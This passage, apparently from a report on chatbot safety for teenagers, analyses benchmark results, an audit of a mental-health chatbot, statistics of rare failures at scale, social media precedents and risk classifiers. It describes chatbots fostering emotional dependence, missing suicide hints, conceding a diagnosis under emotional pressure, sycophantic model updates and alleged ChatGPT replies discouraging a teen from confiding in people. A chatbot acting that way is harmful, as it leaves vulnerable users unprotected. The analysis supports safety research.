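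The added prompt gave the user's age and also included instructions to put safety first, encourage the user to seek support from trusted people, avoid romantic role-play and emotional dependence, refuse harmful requests, and direct anyone in immediate danger to crisis help.

Claude Sonnet 5.5 judged the conversations against 22 criteria, one at a time, and rated the chatbot's handling of each as a pass, a partial pass or a fail. To check these ratings, ten clinicians reviewed 30 conversations, with three reading each one. Sonnet matched the clinicians' majority in 91% of comparisons, but most of these only concerned whether a criterion applied. In the 58 cases where both Sonnet and the clinicians had rated the reply itself, agreement was 0.66 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The clinicians' agreement with one another, measured over all the comparisons, was 0.55. These levels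 of agreement are high enough to trust large differences in the ratings but not small ones.

Sonnet 5.5 was also one of the 18 chatbots, so it graded its own responses. Its grading of them doesn't seem to have been very lenient, since without the added prompt it marked them as failing 31% of criteria, more than twice the rate for GPT-6.1 Sol.

| Failure rate, all 18 chatbots | No added prompt | Teen-aware prompt |
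|---|---|---|
| All criteria | 43.3% | 24.9% |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 54% | 15% |
| Crossing a romantic or sexual boundary | 26% | 5% |
| Helping with dangerous substance use | 56% | 22% |
| Missing indirect signs of suicide risk | 52% | 52% |
| Responding poorly to self-harm | About 75% | About 75% |

Every chatbot did better with the prompt, but failure rates varied widely between chatbots. They ranged from 14.0% for GPT-6.1 Sol to 62.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash without the prompt, and from 7.5% for a version of Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 to 43.6% for Gemini 3.6 Flash with it.

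The improvement in emotional dependence is smaller than it appears in the table, because many replies only moved from a fail to a partial pass. With the prompt, 67% of results were partial passes and about 18% fully met the criterion.

The two rows that didn't improve are the most relevant to suicide. They probably didn't improve because a model can follow the instruction to send teenagers in danger to crisis support only if it notices the danger, and it may not notice if a teenager never mentions suicide. By contrast, the prompt told chatbots plainly not to encourage dependence, and a model can follow that instruction in any conversation.

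The 75% figure for self-harm seems to be based on a criterion that requires a chatbot to check for both suicidal intent and injury after recent self-harm, with no partial credit. A kind reply that included a crisis number but never asked whether the teenager was hurt could therefore fail. That is a shortcoming, but a much less serious one than encouraging self-harm, which the researchers scored separately.

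The headline rates are also higher than the chance of failure in one conversation, because a chatbot failed a criterion if it failed in any branch of the scenario. With nine branches and an independent 10% chance of failure in each, it would fail 61% of the time. Real branches share most of their text, so the effect is smaller than this. Even so, in single branches without the added prompt, the average failure rate was about half the headline figure, at 19.9% when the teenager accepted help and 23.7% when the teenager declined it.

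### What happens when a teenager pushes back

Pushback affected some safeguards more than others. Without the added prompt, failures rose by 11.9 percentage points for substance misuse, 11.8 for mental health diagnosis and 9.7 for medication advice when the simulated teenager used emotional pressure to keep asking after a refusal. The rise appeared in more than 80% of chatbots. With the prompt, failures still rose by 9.9 points for mental health diagnosis but only 4.0 for substance misuse. None of these criteria concerns suicide, so the figures don't show whether pushback makes a chatbot more likely to help a suicidal teenager do something dangerous.

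In one published conversation, a simulated 16-year-old described nightmares about an aunt who used to hit them and asked Claude Sonnet 5.5 whether this was post-traumatic stress disorder. Claude first replied that it couldn't diagnose anyone from a chat. The teenager kept asking and complained of being sent away, and by its seventh reply Claude was calling the disorder likely. When the teenager expressed relief that nobody would tell their parents, Claude confirmed that it had no way to tell them. Its replies were far less dangerous than those alleged in the Raine case, but this conversation also ended with the teenager reassured and no adult informed.

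Some of the failures are debatable. When a simulated 13-year-old was terrified that a lump on their neck was cancer, GPT-6.1 Sol eventually replied that a swollen lymph node was a much more common explanation, and again urged them to see a doctor soon. The judge scored this reply as a forbidden diagnosis, though many doctors would say the same thing to a frightened child.

Declining outside help had the largest effect of all on emotional dependence. Without the prompt, the failure rate on that criterion was 17.6 points higher when the teenager turned down help than when they accepted it, and it rose for 17 of the 18 chatbots. With the prompt, the difference was only 1.6 points. This is encouraging because dependence on a chatbot is most worrying in teenagers who don't want to tell anyone. But an operator can use such a prompt only if it knows, or assumes, that the user is a teenager.

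Nine of the chatbots save the reasoning text they generate before each reply, which gives some idea of where failures occur. Another judging model examined how this text handled warning signs the teenager had mentioned. The reasoning treated them as a safety concern in 69% of opening turns, 79% of the time after a later partial disclosure, and 89% after a full one. Recognition therefore tended to improve rather than weaken as the teenager revealed more.

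Replies still often failed when the model's reasoning identified the risk but didn't plan every step the criterion required. In those cases 58% failed, not much lower than the 66% when the reasoning missed the risk entirely. When it planned every step, 14% failed. Part of this gap may arise because the model is more likely to identify the risk and plan every step in easier cases.

In 6% of cases, the chatbot's reasoning identified the risk, but the chatbot then skipped or postponed a required step, nearly always because the teenager had already refused it. This seems to be one of the clearest ways a conversation can weaken a safeguard. For example, a boy says he doesn't want to tell anyone, so the chatbot doesn't raise the idea again. A school counsellor who thought he was in danger would find another way to ask, even though dropping the subject might be polite in most conversations.

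SAFE-Teen provides better evidence about how pressure affects safeguards than about how conversation length does, because its conversations stop after 20 exchanges. Adam Raine allegedly had many times that number in a single day. If safeguards keep weakening after the twentieth exchange, these figures could understate the problem for the heaviest users. They could also overstate it for ordinary users, because the clinicians wrote difficult scenarios and the researchers used developer interfaces instead of the apps.

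### Simulated users and real ones

Tests like SAFE-Teen can show how a chatbot fails, but not how often real users encounter those failures. Stamatis and colleagues tried to measure this for Ash, a chatbot built for mental health support. They searched 20,000 real conversations from September and December 2025 for any in which a user showed a risk of suicide or self-harm but received no crisis resources.

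A language model read each conversation four times and flagged 800 that might involve such a risk. Ash's separate detection program, which displays a banner with crisis resources, had already caught 456 of these. Psychologists reviewed the other 344 and confirmed a risk in 80. In 77 of the 80, Ash itself had given the user crisis resources. The remaining three, all about self-harm without suicidal intent, were the only failures found.

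Even these three are not obviously bad. In one, Ash didn't mention a hotline but got the user to commit to contacting another person. In another, the user wrote afterwards that the urge to self-harm had gone away. Counting hotline numbers is a crude measure of safety, and it can make a helpful reply look worse than a useless one that includes a number.

The audit could also have missed failures that the judging model didn't flag. To check, clinicians who didn't know how the software had rated the conversations read 600 chosen at random. Six contained suicidal or self-harm content, and Ash had given crisis resources in all six. With no failures in 600, Stamatis and colleagues conclude that the true failure rate is unlikely to be above 0.5% of all conversations.

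This figure is much less reassuring than it sounds, because only 1% of the sampled conversations involved any risk. A chatbot that never gave crisis resources would have failed in just 1% of conversations. Ash's failure rate when there is a risk is more useful, and six successes out of six are statistically compatible with a rate of up to 46%. The full audit suggests that the rate is much lower. If 1% of the 20,000 conversations involved a risk, the three known failures would be 1.5% of about 200 such conversations.

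This 1.5% and SAFE-Teen's 52% measure different things. The Ash audit checked whether a user at risk received crisis resources at some point. SAFE-Teen tested whether a chatbot noticed hints, asked about them, and continued to respond well after the teenager refused help. A chatbot could reliably provide crisis resources and still do badly on SAFE-Teen. Simulations probably do exaggerate how often failures happen, because most real users don't bring a chatbot the kind of case that a clinician would write to test it, but comparing these two figures doesn't show by how much.

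The products and users differ too. Ash is trained for conversations about mental health, and a second program checks for signs of danger. On the Center for Countering Digital Hate's suicide and self-harm prompts, the Ash model without that program gave harmful replies 0.4% of the time, compared with 12% for GPT-5. The audit covered people who had chosen a mental health app and agreed to share their data, not teenagers who had started with homework and ended up talking about despair. Four of the study's six authors work for Ash's maker, but clinicians reviewed the random sample blind, which makes the result more credible than a company's automated score.

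The audit is also weak evidence about long conversations, because it included any conversation of at least three messages and many may have been short. Still, real conversations can reveal things that a scripted test would probably miss. One Ash user had a private shorthand for self-harm, and the detection program did not recognise it when the user later used it without explanation. The conversational model understood the shorthand from earlier messages and gave crisis resources.

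No outside group seems to have published a comparable audit of teenagers' conversations with ChatGPT, Gemini or Character.AI, so the best available estimate is rough. Current models probably handle most explicit statements about suicide acceptably, miss a substantial share of hints, and do worse on some safeguards when a teenager resists. Estimates of how much worse they get after hundreds of messages are still mostly guesses, even though the Raine case is about a conversation of that length.

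## Why rare failures become regular events at scale

A chatbot that responds well in nearly every conversation about suicide can still fail a lot of people if enough of them have such conversations. The basic arithmetic is:

expected failures = exposures × failure rate

An exposure is one occasion on which the chatbot could fail, such as a conversation with a suicidal user. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) applies this formula to safety test results, and the answer depends heavily on what counts as a failure. The researchers calculate one rate for harmful replies, a second that also includes every other reply that isn't a refusal, and a third that adds gibberish. The second would be a poor choice for conversations about suicide because it would count a kind and careful reply as a failure.

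The numbers below are counts of bad replies, not deaths. To estimate harm, you would have to multiply them by the chance that a bad reply leads to an injury, which nobody has measured.

### How many people bring suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT

The only large estimate comes from OpenAI, which reported in October 2025 that about 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so that is about 1.2 million people a week, according to the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress*. Possible signs of psychosis or mania appeared in 0.07% of users, or 560,000 people, though the two groups partly overlap.

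OpenAI also estimated that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. By the company's count, users were sending about 18 billion messages a week in mid-2025, so roughly 9 million a week would contain such signs. For comparison, the 988 crisis line, which serves only the US, handles well over 100,000 calls, texts and chats a week.

OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change these estimates a lot because the events are so rare. If its software wrongly flagged one user in a thousand, those errors would make up two-thirds of the 0.15%. But the 0.15% also leaves out people who only hint at what they are planning. It can't be turned into a yearly total either, because the number of people in a year could be anywhere from 1.2 million, if the same people came back every week, to about 62 million, if nobody came back. Both extremes are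 implausible.

OpenAI didn't break the figure down by age. Based on Pew's survey, about 12 million American teenagers have used ChatGPT. If all of them used it every week and 0.15% showed explicit signs, that would be about 18,000 teenagers a week. The real number could be lower because many of them use it less often, or higher because teenagers are more likely than adults to think about suicide.

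OpenAI doesn't seem to have published a newer estimate. Its *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* has usage data from 2026, but only for users over 18. At a billion weekly users, the same 0.15% would be 1.5 million people.

Suppose each of the 1.2 million people has one relevant conversation a week. The table compares the number of failures this would produce with the chance that a test of 1,000 similar conversations would reveal the problem.

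| Failure rate | Expected failures per week | Chance that a test of 1,000 finds at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 12,000 | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,200 | 63% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 120 | 10% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 12 | 1% |

A failure that happens in one conversation in 100,000 would almost certainly escape the test, and then happen about 600 times a year.

### What a clean test can rule out

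A chatbot that passes every test conversation may never fail, or it may fail too rarely for the test to detect. Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three to estimate how high the failure rate could still be.

Let p be the true failure rate and n the number of test conversations. If the conversations are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run is the one that would produce such a run 5% of the time:

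(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

If a test of 10,000 conversations finds no failures, we can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is no higher than about 3 in 10,000. At 1.2 million conversations a week, that would allow up to 360 failures a week. This is an upper limit, and the real number could be zero. In the audit of the mental health chatbot Ash, 600 random conversations contained no failures, which by the same reasoning put the failure rate at no more than 0.5%.

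A company would need 3.6 million conversations without a failure to lower the limit to one expected failure a week, which is about 110 times as many conversations as the SAFE-Teen researchers ran. It would arguably need to start again after each major update, because the earlier results came from the old model.

The rule is also more generous than most real tests deserve:

- The conversations have to be independent. SAFE-Teen produced 32,555 conversations from only 106 scenarios. If a failure depends mostly on the teenager's situation, 106 is closer to the real sample size, and even a perfect score would allow a failure rate of almost 3%.
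- The judge has to catch every failure. A judge that misses half of them doubles the limit, from 360 a week to 720.
- The test conversations have to resemble real ones, and a company can't fully check this before release.

In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026), researchers typically found no failures in 2,000 runs of a model, either before or after extra training, so they couldn't tell whether the training had helped. By the rule of three, each version could have had a failure rate of up to 0.15%, which would be 1,800 failures a week among ChatGPT's suicidal users. A much larger and more expensive sample showed that the training had made failures rarer.

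The same problem would arise with a real safeguard. Suppose an update cuts the failure rate from 1 in 1,000 to 0.35 in 1,000. Researchers would need about 25,000 conversations with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop. OpenAI can collect that many relevant conversations in a few hours, but an outside group would struggle to do so.

*ALE* proposes a way to estimate the rate of rare failures with less testing. The researchers push the model in the direction opposite to its extra training until failures are common enough to count, then use those counts to estimate the rate in the normal model. They warn that extending a hand-fitted line would be reckless, because the line fails just outside the range used to fit it.

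*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) has a theorem on the same limit. For any fixed way of scoring replies, there is a harm rate below which a test that finds no harm gives no useful evidence of safety, however varied the prompts. That rate depends on the safety threshold and on how many trials the testers can run. For example, a chatbot that fails once in 100,000 conversations would pass a test of 1,000 conversations about 99% of the time. A perfect chatbot would always pass, so a pass hardly distinguishes the two.

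When a failure is too rare for a test to detect reliably, testers can count something more common. According to the paper, a stricter judge that also flags borderline replies raises the measured rate, which can make it high enough for a test to pick up. SAFE-Teen does something similar when it fails a chatbot for not asking whether a teenager is hurt. But the score then measures shortcomings much milder than the harm people are worried about.

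Another way is to look more closely at near misses. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from the fact that a model gives different replies to the same message. A message may get a safe reply when testers try it once and a dangerous reply once in 500 attempts. The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, forecast the risk in three steps:

1. They estimate how likely each test message is to produce a bad reply.
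2. They take the ten messages with the highest probabilities, p, and convert each to a score, −ln(−ln p).
3. They fit a straight line relating these scores to the logarithm of the number of messages, and extend it to the number expected after release.

The method focuses on the worst messages because they account for much of the risk. For example, if one message in 10,000 is dangerous, with a 50% chance of a bad reply, and the rest have no risk, a test of 1,000 messages has about a 90% chance of including no dangerous messages. Among 1.2 million messages, about 120 would be dangerous and about 60 would get a bad reply.

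When Jones and colleagues used 900 messages to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. That is impressive for a hundredfold extrapolation, but a forecast of 360 failures a week that is accurate to within a factor of ten could mean a true number anywhere from 36 to 3,600. The experiments used requests for dangerous information, and nobody seems to have tried the method on conversations with suicidal users, where the danger may build up over many messages.

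### When growth cancels an improvement

OpenAI estimated that its safeguards and the model update of October 2025 had cut the rate of replies about suicide and self-harm that fell short of its standards by 65%. If exposure stayed the same, the number of such replies would also fall by 65%. But if exposure grows by a factor g while the failure rate falls by a share c, the number of failures changes by a factor of:

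g × (1 − c)

If the failure rate falls by 65%, the number of failures returns to its old level once usage reaches about 2.9 times its original level (1/0.35). If the rate falls by 80%, the same happens once usage reaches five times its original level.

ChatGPT's weekly users doubled from about 400 million to 800 million between February and October 2025. Another 2.9-fold increase, to 2.3 billion, will be hard to reach quickly. But exposure can also grow because the same users confide more. In the RAND surveys, the share of under-18s who had asked a chatbot for advice about their feelings roughly doubled in eight or nine months.

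The improvement still matters. Each user would be 65% less likely to get a bad reply, and without the update there would be 2.9 times as many failures. A parent deciding whether to allow ChatGPT should care about the failure rate, while a health agency deciding how much attention to give the problem should also care about the total number of failures.

OpenAI published the percentage cut but not the rate it started from, so outsiders can't calculate how many failures remain. A 65% cut would leave 420 failures a week if there had been 1,200, or 42,000 if there had been 120,000. Many of the failing replies would be harmless, since a reply can miss one part of OpenAI's standard without encouraging anyone to do anything.

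### What else scale changes

As a product gains users, the kinds of people using it also change, which the arithmetic so far does not account for. Jones and colleagues assume that test messages and real messages come from the same source, but they acknowledge that the two may differ.

A small group of users can account for a large share of failures. Suppose a chatbot fails in 0.1% of conversations with most users, but in 5% of conversations with a group that makes up 1% of them, perhaps teenagers who write in slang or in a language the company barely tested. Testing without this group would give a failure rate of 0.1%. The true average would be about 0.15%, and about a third of all failures would affect that 1%. OpenAI's network of nearly 300 physicians and psychologists, who have practised in 60 countries, should help, but clinicians can't write test cases for every way a 14-year-old might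 talk about wanting to die.

A large chatbot's failures also tend to happen together. If 10,000 counsellors each have a 1% chance of picking up a dangerous habit, about 100 of them will, and their colleagues may notice. If one model does the work of all 10,000, there is a 1% chance that every client is exposed to the habit at once. The expected number of failures is the same, but if the model fails, it affects about a hundred times as many clients as the 100 counsellors would. The overly agreeable GPT-4o update of April 2025, which reached all of ChatGPT's users within days, was a mild example.

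Large numbers of users also find uses that nobody planned. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022 as a research preview. Most young people who use AI for their mental health use tools that nobody designed for that purpose. A test for emotional reliance would have been hard to write in 2022, when few people had spent months talking to a chatbot. Even developers who guessed the risk would have had to weigh it against dozens of other possible problems, many of which never became serious.

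### The control dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early on, a technology is easy to change, but its effects are hard to foresee. By the time the effects are clear, people and businesses depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. He mentions an early British royal commission on the motor car, which thought the worst problem would be dust from untarred roads.

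Collingridge recommended choosing technologies and policies that are easy to correct when they turn out to be wrong, and watching for signs that they are. He didn't think better forecasting would solve the problem.

This advice seems to suit chatbots better than roads because a company can replace a model overnight, but users can become attached to a particular version. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, many users protested, some describing it as a friend, and the company restored it for paying subscribers within days. It did not retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT until February 2026. Users' dependence on the model, which worried GPT-4o's critics, made a technically trivial change hard.

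### What happened with social media

Social media is the closest precedent for a product that reached most teenagers before anyone understood its effects on them. Instagram launched in 2010. Molly Russell, a London schoolgirl, died in 2017, and an inquest found in September 2022 that online content had contributed to her death.

In *Regulation 28 Report to Prevent Future Deaths*, the coroner, Andrew Walker, explained how the platforms' design had played a part. Algorithms had produced "binge periods" of images, videos and text, some of which Molly had not asked for. Some of the content discouraged talking to people who might have helped, much as ChatGPT allegedly did with Adam Raine. The platforms did not check Molly's age when she signed up, and her parents couldn't see what she was viewing. Walker recommended that the government consider separate platforms for children, age checks and an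 independent regulator.

The official listing, *Molly Russell* (2022), shows that all four companies that received the coroner's report replied. Molly's father told reporters that Meta, which owns Instagram, had shown no "significant change in direction" and that only regulation would end the companies' inertia (Malay Mail, 2023). The Online Safety Act became law in October 2023, and its main duties to protect children took effect in July 2025, almost eight years after Molly died.

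By then the companies had known about many of the risks for years. Much of the evidence for this comes from internal documents that emerged in American lawsuits:

- A 2018 Meta document estimated that four million children under 13 had Instagram accounts, which the company's rules did not allow, according to Radsch (2026), in *Courts Find Platforms Addictive and Dangerous by Design*.
- Another Meta memo found that 11-year-olds were four times as likely to keep returning to Instagram as to competing apps, as Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026) reports.
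- In 2023 Meta found that one Instagram feature had recommended adult groomers to nearly two million minors in three months. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Verdicts Highlight the Role of Meta and YouTube’s Design* adds that 22% of these recommendations led to a request to follow the account.
- Very few minors used safety tools such as screen-time limits and break reminders, in many cases fewer than 2%. Meta had correctly forecast that 99% of teenagers would not opt in to its "take a break" feature.

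If 2% of teenagers turn on a chatbot safeguard, it can't help the other 98%, however well it works. Safeguards that are on by default can help many more teenagers.

In an opinion piece that draws on Bloomberg's reporting, Radsch writes that TikTok built a safer version of its recommendation algorithm in 2021, meant to stop users getting stuck in loops of harmful videos. To find out whether the change would reduce engagement, TikTok kept about 10% of its US users, around 15 million people, on the older version. One of them was a 16-year-old boy who died by suicide in 2022. TikTok later reviewed the videos it had shown him in his last two weeks and found that three-quarters had themes of suicide, hopelessness or self-harm. The review can't show how much the videos contributed to his death.

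Testing a safeguard on a random group of users first can be a good way to learn whether it works. But according to Radsch, TikTok's experiment measured engagement rather than safety. She argues that companies should not run such experiments on children without something like the ethics review that universities require.

Juries decided the first such cases in March 2026. A New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading consumers about the safety of its platforms and failing to protect young users from predators. The next day, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent and awarded $6 million to a 20-year-old woman who had used YouTube since she was six. Her lawyers focused on design features such as autoplay and infinite scroll because a federal law, Section 230, largely protects platforms from liability for what users post.

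The companies blamed her difficulties at home and noted that her therapist had never recorded social media as a factor. The judge refused a new trial in June, and both companies have appealed, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). In August, a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to change its products and pay an additional sum of more than half a billion dollars, mostly to fund treatment for teenagers. Meta said it would appeal that order too.

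Later that month Meta settled with most of the country. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) counts 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories in the main agreement, worth up to $17.1 billion, and a separate deal with Texas for more than $1 billion. The main terms for users under 18, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026), are:

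- a daily limit of two hours and a block from midnight to 6 a.m., which only a parent can lift
- no notifications at night or during school hours, unless someone changes the default
- no display of like counts, and no filters that imitate cosmetic surgery
- age checks to detect users under 18 and remove those under 13
- an independent auditor with access to Meta's information, who can report concerns to the states.

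The judge approved the deal the day it was announced, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*, but a Fortune article (2026) two days later described it as still awaiting approval. Meta admitted no wrongdoing.

Collingridge was half right about this case. The effects were hard for the public to see early on, but the companies had much of the relevant information from at least 2018. Changing the products was also fairly easy technically, since Meta agreed to make most of the changes within months. The obstacle was each company's fear of losing teenagers' attention to its rivals.

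In its settlement, Meta accepted that it could impose stricter limits on teenagers, but only if its competitors have to as well. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) explains that about $5 billion of the payment depends on TikTok, YouTube and Snap taking on similar obligations. If they do, Meta's daily limit will fall to one hour and its night block will run from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m.

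It is too early to say whether the limits will work. Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford, told Bansal and Hendrix that the settlement doesn't restrict infinite scroll. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a platform safety group, expects the audit reports to be confidential, so parents won't be able to judge the results. An expert quoted in the Harvard Gazette's *Will Meta settlement reduce physical, mental health risks for young users?* (2026) thinks a determined teenager could get around Meta's efforts to identify secondary accounts. The payment isn't much of a deterrent either, since $17 billion over ten years works out to slightly less than 1% of Meta's recent annual revenue a year.

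### Whether social media harmed teenagers in general

The evidence is too weak to conclude that social media damaged a generation's mental health, or that chatbots will do the same. The Los Angeles jury had to decide only whether the woman's use of the platforms was a "substantial factor" in her problems and whether the design was at fault, not whether the platforms had created those problems. A settlement without an admission proves even less about cause.

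Meta says that teenagers' mental health is "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single app." The company has an obvious interest in saying so, but some independent researchers are also cautious. A committee of the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine reviewed the research in 2023 and did not find that social media had changed adolescents' health across the population. The US Surgeon General's advisory that year cited a finding that teenagers who spend more than three hours a day on social media have about double the risk of symptoms of depression and anxiety. But this may be because unhappy teenagers spend more time on their phones, and studies of chatbots have the same problem.

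The better evidence for harm comes from Facebook's gradual opening to American colleges between 2004 and 2006. The economists Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin compared students at colleges that had Facebook with students at colleges that didn't yet, and found that its arrival worsened mental health by about 0.085 of a standard deviation. The average effect is small and concerns college students using a very early version of Facebook, but this comparison is much more convincing than one between heavy and light users.

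ChatGPT became available in most of the world on a single day, so researchers can't compare places that got it early with places that got it later. Releasing a product to everyone at once exposes more people to its effects and makes those effects harder to measure. A company that released a feature for teenagers one region at a time would finish the release a few months later, but it would have much better evidence about whether the feature was safe.

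The experience with social media suggests that companies can know about specific dangers long before outsiders do, that voluntary safety tools may reach almost nobody, and that governments may act while scientists still disagree about the average effect. This is a narrower conclusion than "chatbots are the next tobacco". The response may also be faster this time. Bernard and Hendrix note that the October 2026 state lawsuits against OpenAI repeat many of the claims against Meta, and King told Bansal and Hendrix that AI developers won't have "5-7 years to drag out their kid/teen strategy." Character.AI closed open-ended chat to under-18s 13 months after the first lawsuit over a teenager's death, whereas nearly nine years passed between Molly Russell's death and Meta's settlement.

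### The case for scale

Large companies also have advantages over small ones in preventing harm, starting with data. With 1.2 million relevant conversations a week, a failure that happens once in a million conversations will come up about once a week. A small app with 1,000 a week would see it about once in 19 years and would probably dismiss it as a fluke.

Large companies can also afford to spend more on safeguards because they can spread the cost over more users. A safeguard that took $80 million to develop would cost ten cents per user for a company with 800 million users, but $80 per user for an app with one million. More than 170 clinicians helped OpenAI with its October 2025 update by writing ideal replies and rating the model's answers, and few small companion apps could pay for that kind of help.

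Because one company controls the chatbot, a mistake can spread to all users at once, but the company can also undo it for everyone almost as quickly. Retraining thousands of counsellors takes years and never quite reaches all of them, whereas OpenAI cut substandard replies about suicide by an estimated 65% with one round of changes. It also began withdrawing the overly agreeable GPT-4o update within days.

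If teenagers left ChatGPT for many smaller products, that would not necessarily help either. The total number of conversations about suicide might stay the same, and the failure rate could easily rise. In the tests by Singapore's regulator and FAR.AI, the companion apps did far worse than GPT-5.5 with simulated users in crisis.

The benefits of chatbots grow with use too. Suppose that a share b of conversations helps the user by an amount B on average, and a share h hurts the user by an amount H. With N conversations, the net effect is:

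N × (bB − hH)

Growing from a thousand users to a billion makes a chatbot's net effect larger but doesn't change whether it is good or bad, provided that the new users resemble the old ones. If a conversation made 5% of the 1.2 million people a little less likely to hurt themselves, that would help 60,000 people a week, but lawsuits wouldn't show this benefit.

This is a good objection to treating a large number of failures as proof that a chatbot does more harm than good. But nobody knows b or B for suicidal teenagers, because the best trials tested other products on other people. Even if the chatbot does more good than harm, that wouldn't excuse failures the company could have prevented, just as a manufacturer whose vaccine saves thousands of lives must still check for contaminated batches.

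The argument from central control also assumes that the company will use that control. TikTok had a safer algorithm but kept millions of Americans on the old one to see what it would lose by switching. With dozens of lawsuits pending, OpenAI perhaps has a stronger reason to fix its failures now, but it can fix only the failures it finds. Its staff can't read 18 billion messages a week, so they depend on software to pick out the conversations that need attention.

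## Identifying teenagers and users in danger

Most safeguards for teenagers work only if the company knows whether a user is in danger and whether they are under 18. There are so many users that software has to make both judgements, using classifiers that sort people into groups based on imperfect signs. Every classifier makes mistakes, and the number depends partly on its quality and partly on how common the condition it detects is.

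### How a message sets off an alarm

Suppose a 15-year-old girl writes to a chatbot at 11 p.m. that she is tired of being a problem for everyone. A typical detection system handles this in four steps:

1. The software gathers signals, such as the new message, her earlier ones, the age on her account and how long she has been chatting.
2. A classifier, a program that has learned from examples labelled by people, turns these signals into a score, say 0.62.
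3. The software compares the score with a threshold that the company chose in advance.
4. If the score is above the threshold, the software takes an action, such as showing a crisis-line number or alerting a parent.

The system would flag the girl at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.9. If the company chooses the lower threshold, it will catch more people in danger but also raise more false alarms.

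She doesn't mention suicide, so her message could easily get a low score. Common Sense Media (2025) reported that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI had become better at handling explicit statements about suicide and self-harm, but still consistently failed to recognise other signs of mental illness in teenagers.

### Why most alarms are false

Recall is the share of real cases that a detector flags, and precision is the share of flagged cases that are real. A detector can have high recall but low precision if the condition is rare.

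Take a million users, of whom 1,500 are in danger. That is 0.15%, the same share as in OpenAI's estimate for weekly ChatGPT users. Suppose a detector catches 95% of these people and correctly clears 99% of everyone else:

| | In danger | Not in danger | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,425 | 9,985 | 11,410 |
| Not flagged | 75 | 988,515 | 988,590 |
| Total | 1,500 | 998,500 | 1,000,000 |

The precision is 1,425 / 11,410, or 12.5%, so seven out of eight flagged users are not in danger. If b is the base rate, R the recall and F the share of safe users whom the detector wrongly flags, then:

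precision = bR / (bR + (1 − b)F)

To get half its alarms right, this detector would have to cut F from 1% to about 0.14% without missing anyone new.

OpenAI compares finding unsafe conversations to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. If a million people take a test that is right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people, it finds 99 of the 100 who are sick but also flags 9,999 who are healthy. OpenAI says it has to accept some false alarms to catch a useful share of unsafe conversations.

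The detector in the example is also better than one that wrongly flags 1% of messages, because it wrongly flags only 1% of safe users in a whole week. ChatGPT users send roughly 25 messages a week on average. At that rate, a detector that wrongly flagged 1% of messages would flag about 22% of safe users at least once in a given week, if its errors were independent.

Doctors deal with low precision by following a positive screening test with a more careful one, and a chatbot company can do the same. If a second check removed 90% of the false alarms and kept 95% of the real ones, precision would rise to about 58%, while recall would fall from 95% to 90%.

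People could do this second check, but with a billion weekly users, the detector would flag 11.4 million people a week. At five minutes each, the company would need almost 24,000 full-time reviewers. For the roughly 12 million American teenagers who have used ChatGPT, the same rates would produce at most about 137,000 flags a week, which fewer than 300 reviewers could handle. Careful review is therefore much more affordable for teenagers than for all users, provided the company knows which users are teenagers.

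### The flagged messages in the Raine case

According to Edelson PC's complaint, OpenAI's moderation software scored every message and image that Adam Raine sent. Flagged messages allegedly rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025. Of the 377 flagged messages, 181 scored above 50% for self-harm and 23 scored above 90%.

If these figures are right, the software would have flagged Adam 23 times even with a threshold of 90%, so low precision can't explain the lack of further action. ChatGPT's memory had also allegedly recorded that he was 16. But according to the complaint, OpenAI's systems never stopped a conversation with him.

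The lawyers point out that ChatGPT refused other requests, such as those for copyrighted text. So OpenAI could make the chatbot refuse, but ending the conversation might have left Adam alone with his plans. The more serious gap is that, as far as the complaint shows, none of the flags led a person to look at the conversation or tell his parents. In its defence, OpenAI cites the chatbot's referrals to help, but these relied on Adam to follow them up.

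The complaint also alleges that the system rated the last image Adam uploaded, on the day he died, at 0% for self-harm risk, although it had months of messages that made the image's meaning clear. A classifier that scores each image separately doesn't use those messages.

It is unclear when these scores were produced. The complaint presents them as what OpenAI's systems recorded at the time, but it names the Moderation API, which outside developers can also use. The lawyers might have run the messages through it later, in which case the scores would show what OpenAI could have detected, but not what its staff or software had noticed.

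The lawyers also say that, according to OpenAI's documentation, this tool detects self-harm content with up to 99.8% accuracy. Accuracy is the share of all cases that a classifier gets right, so it is a poor measure of how well the classifier detects rare conditions. If 0.15% of users are in danger, a program that never flags anyone is 99.85% accurate.

### What a company can do with a warning

Whether 12.5% precision is good enough depends on the action. Suppose acting brings a benefit B if the person is in danger and a cost C if they are not. With a probability p that the alarm is real, acting is worthwhile when pB > (1 − p)C, or:

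p > C / (B + C)

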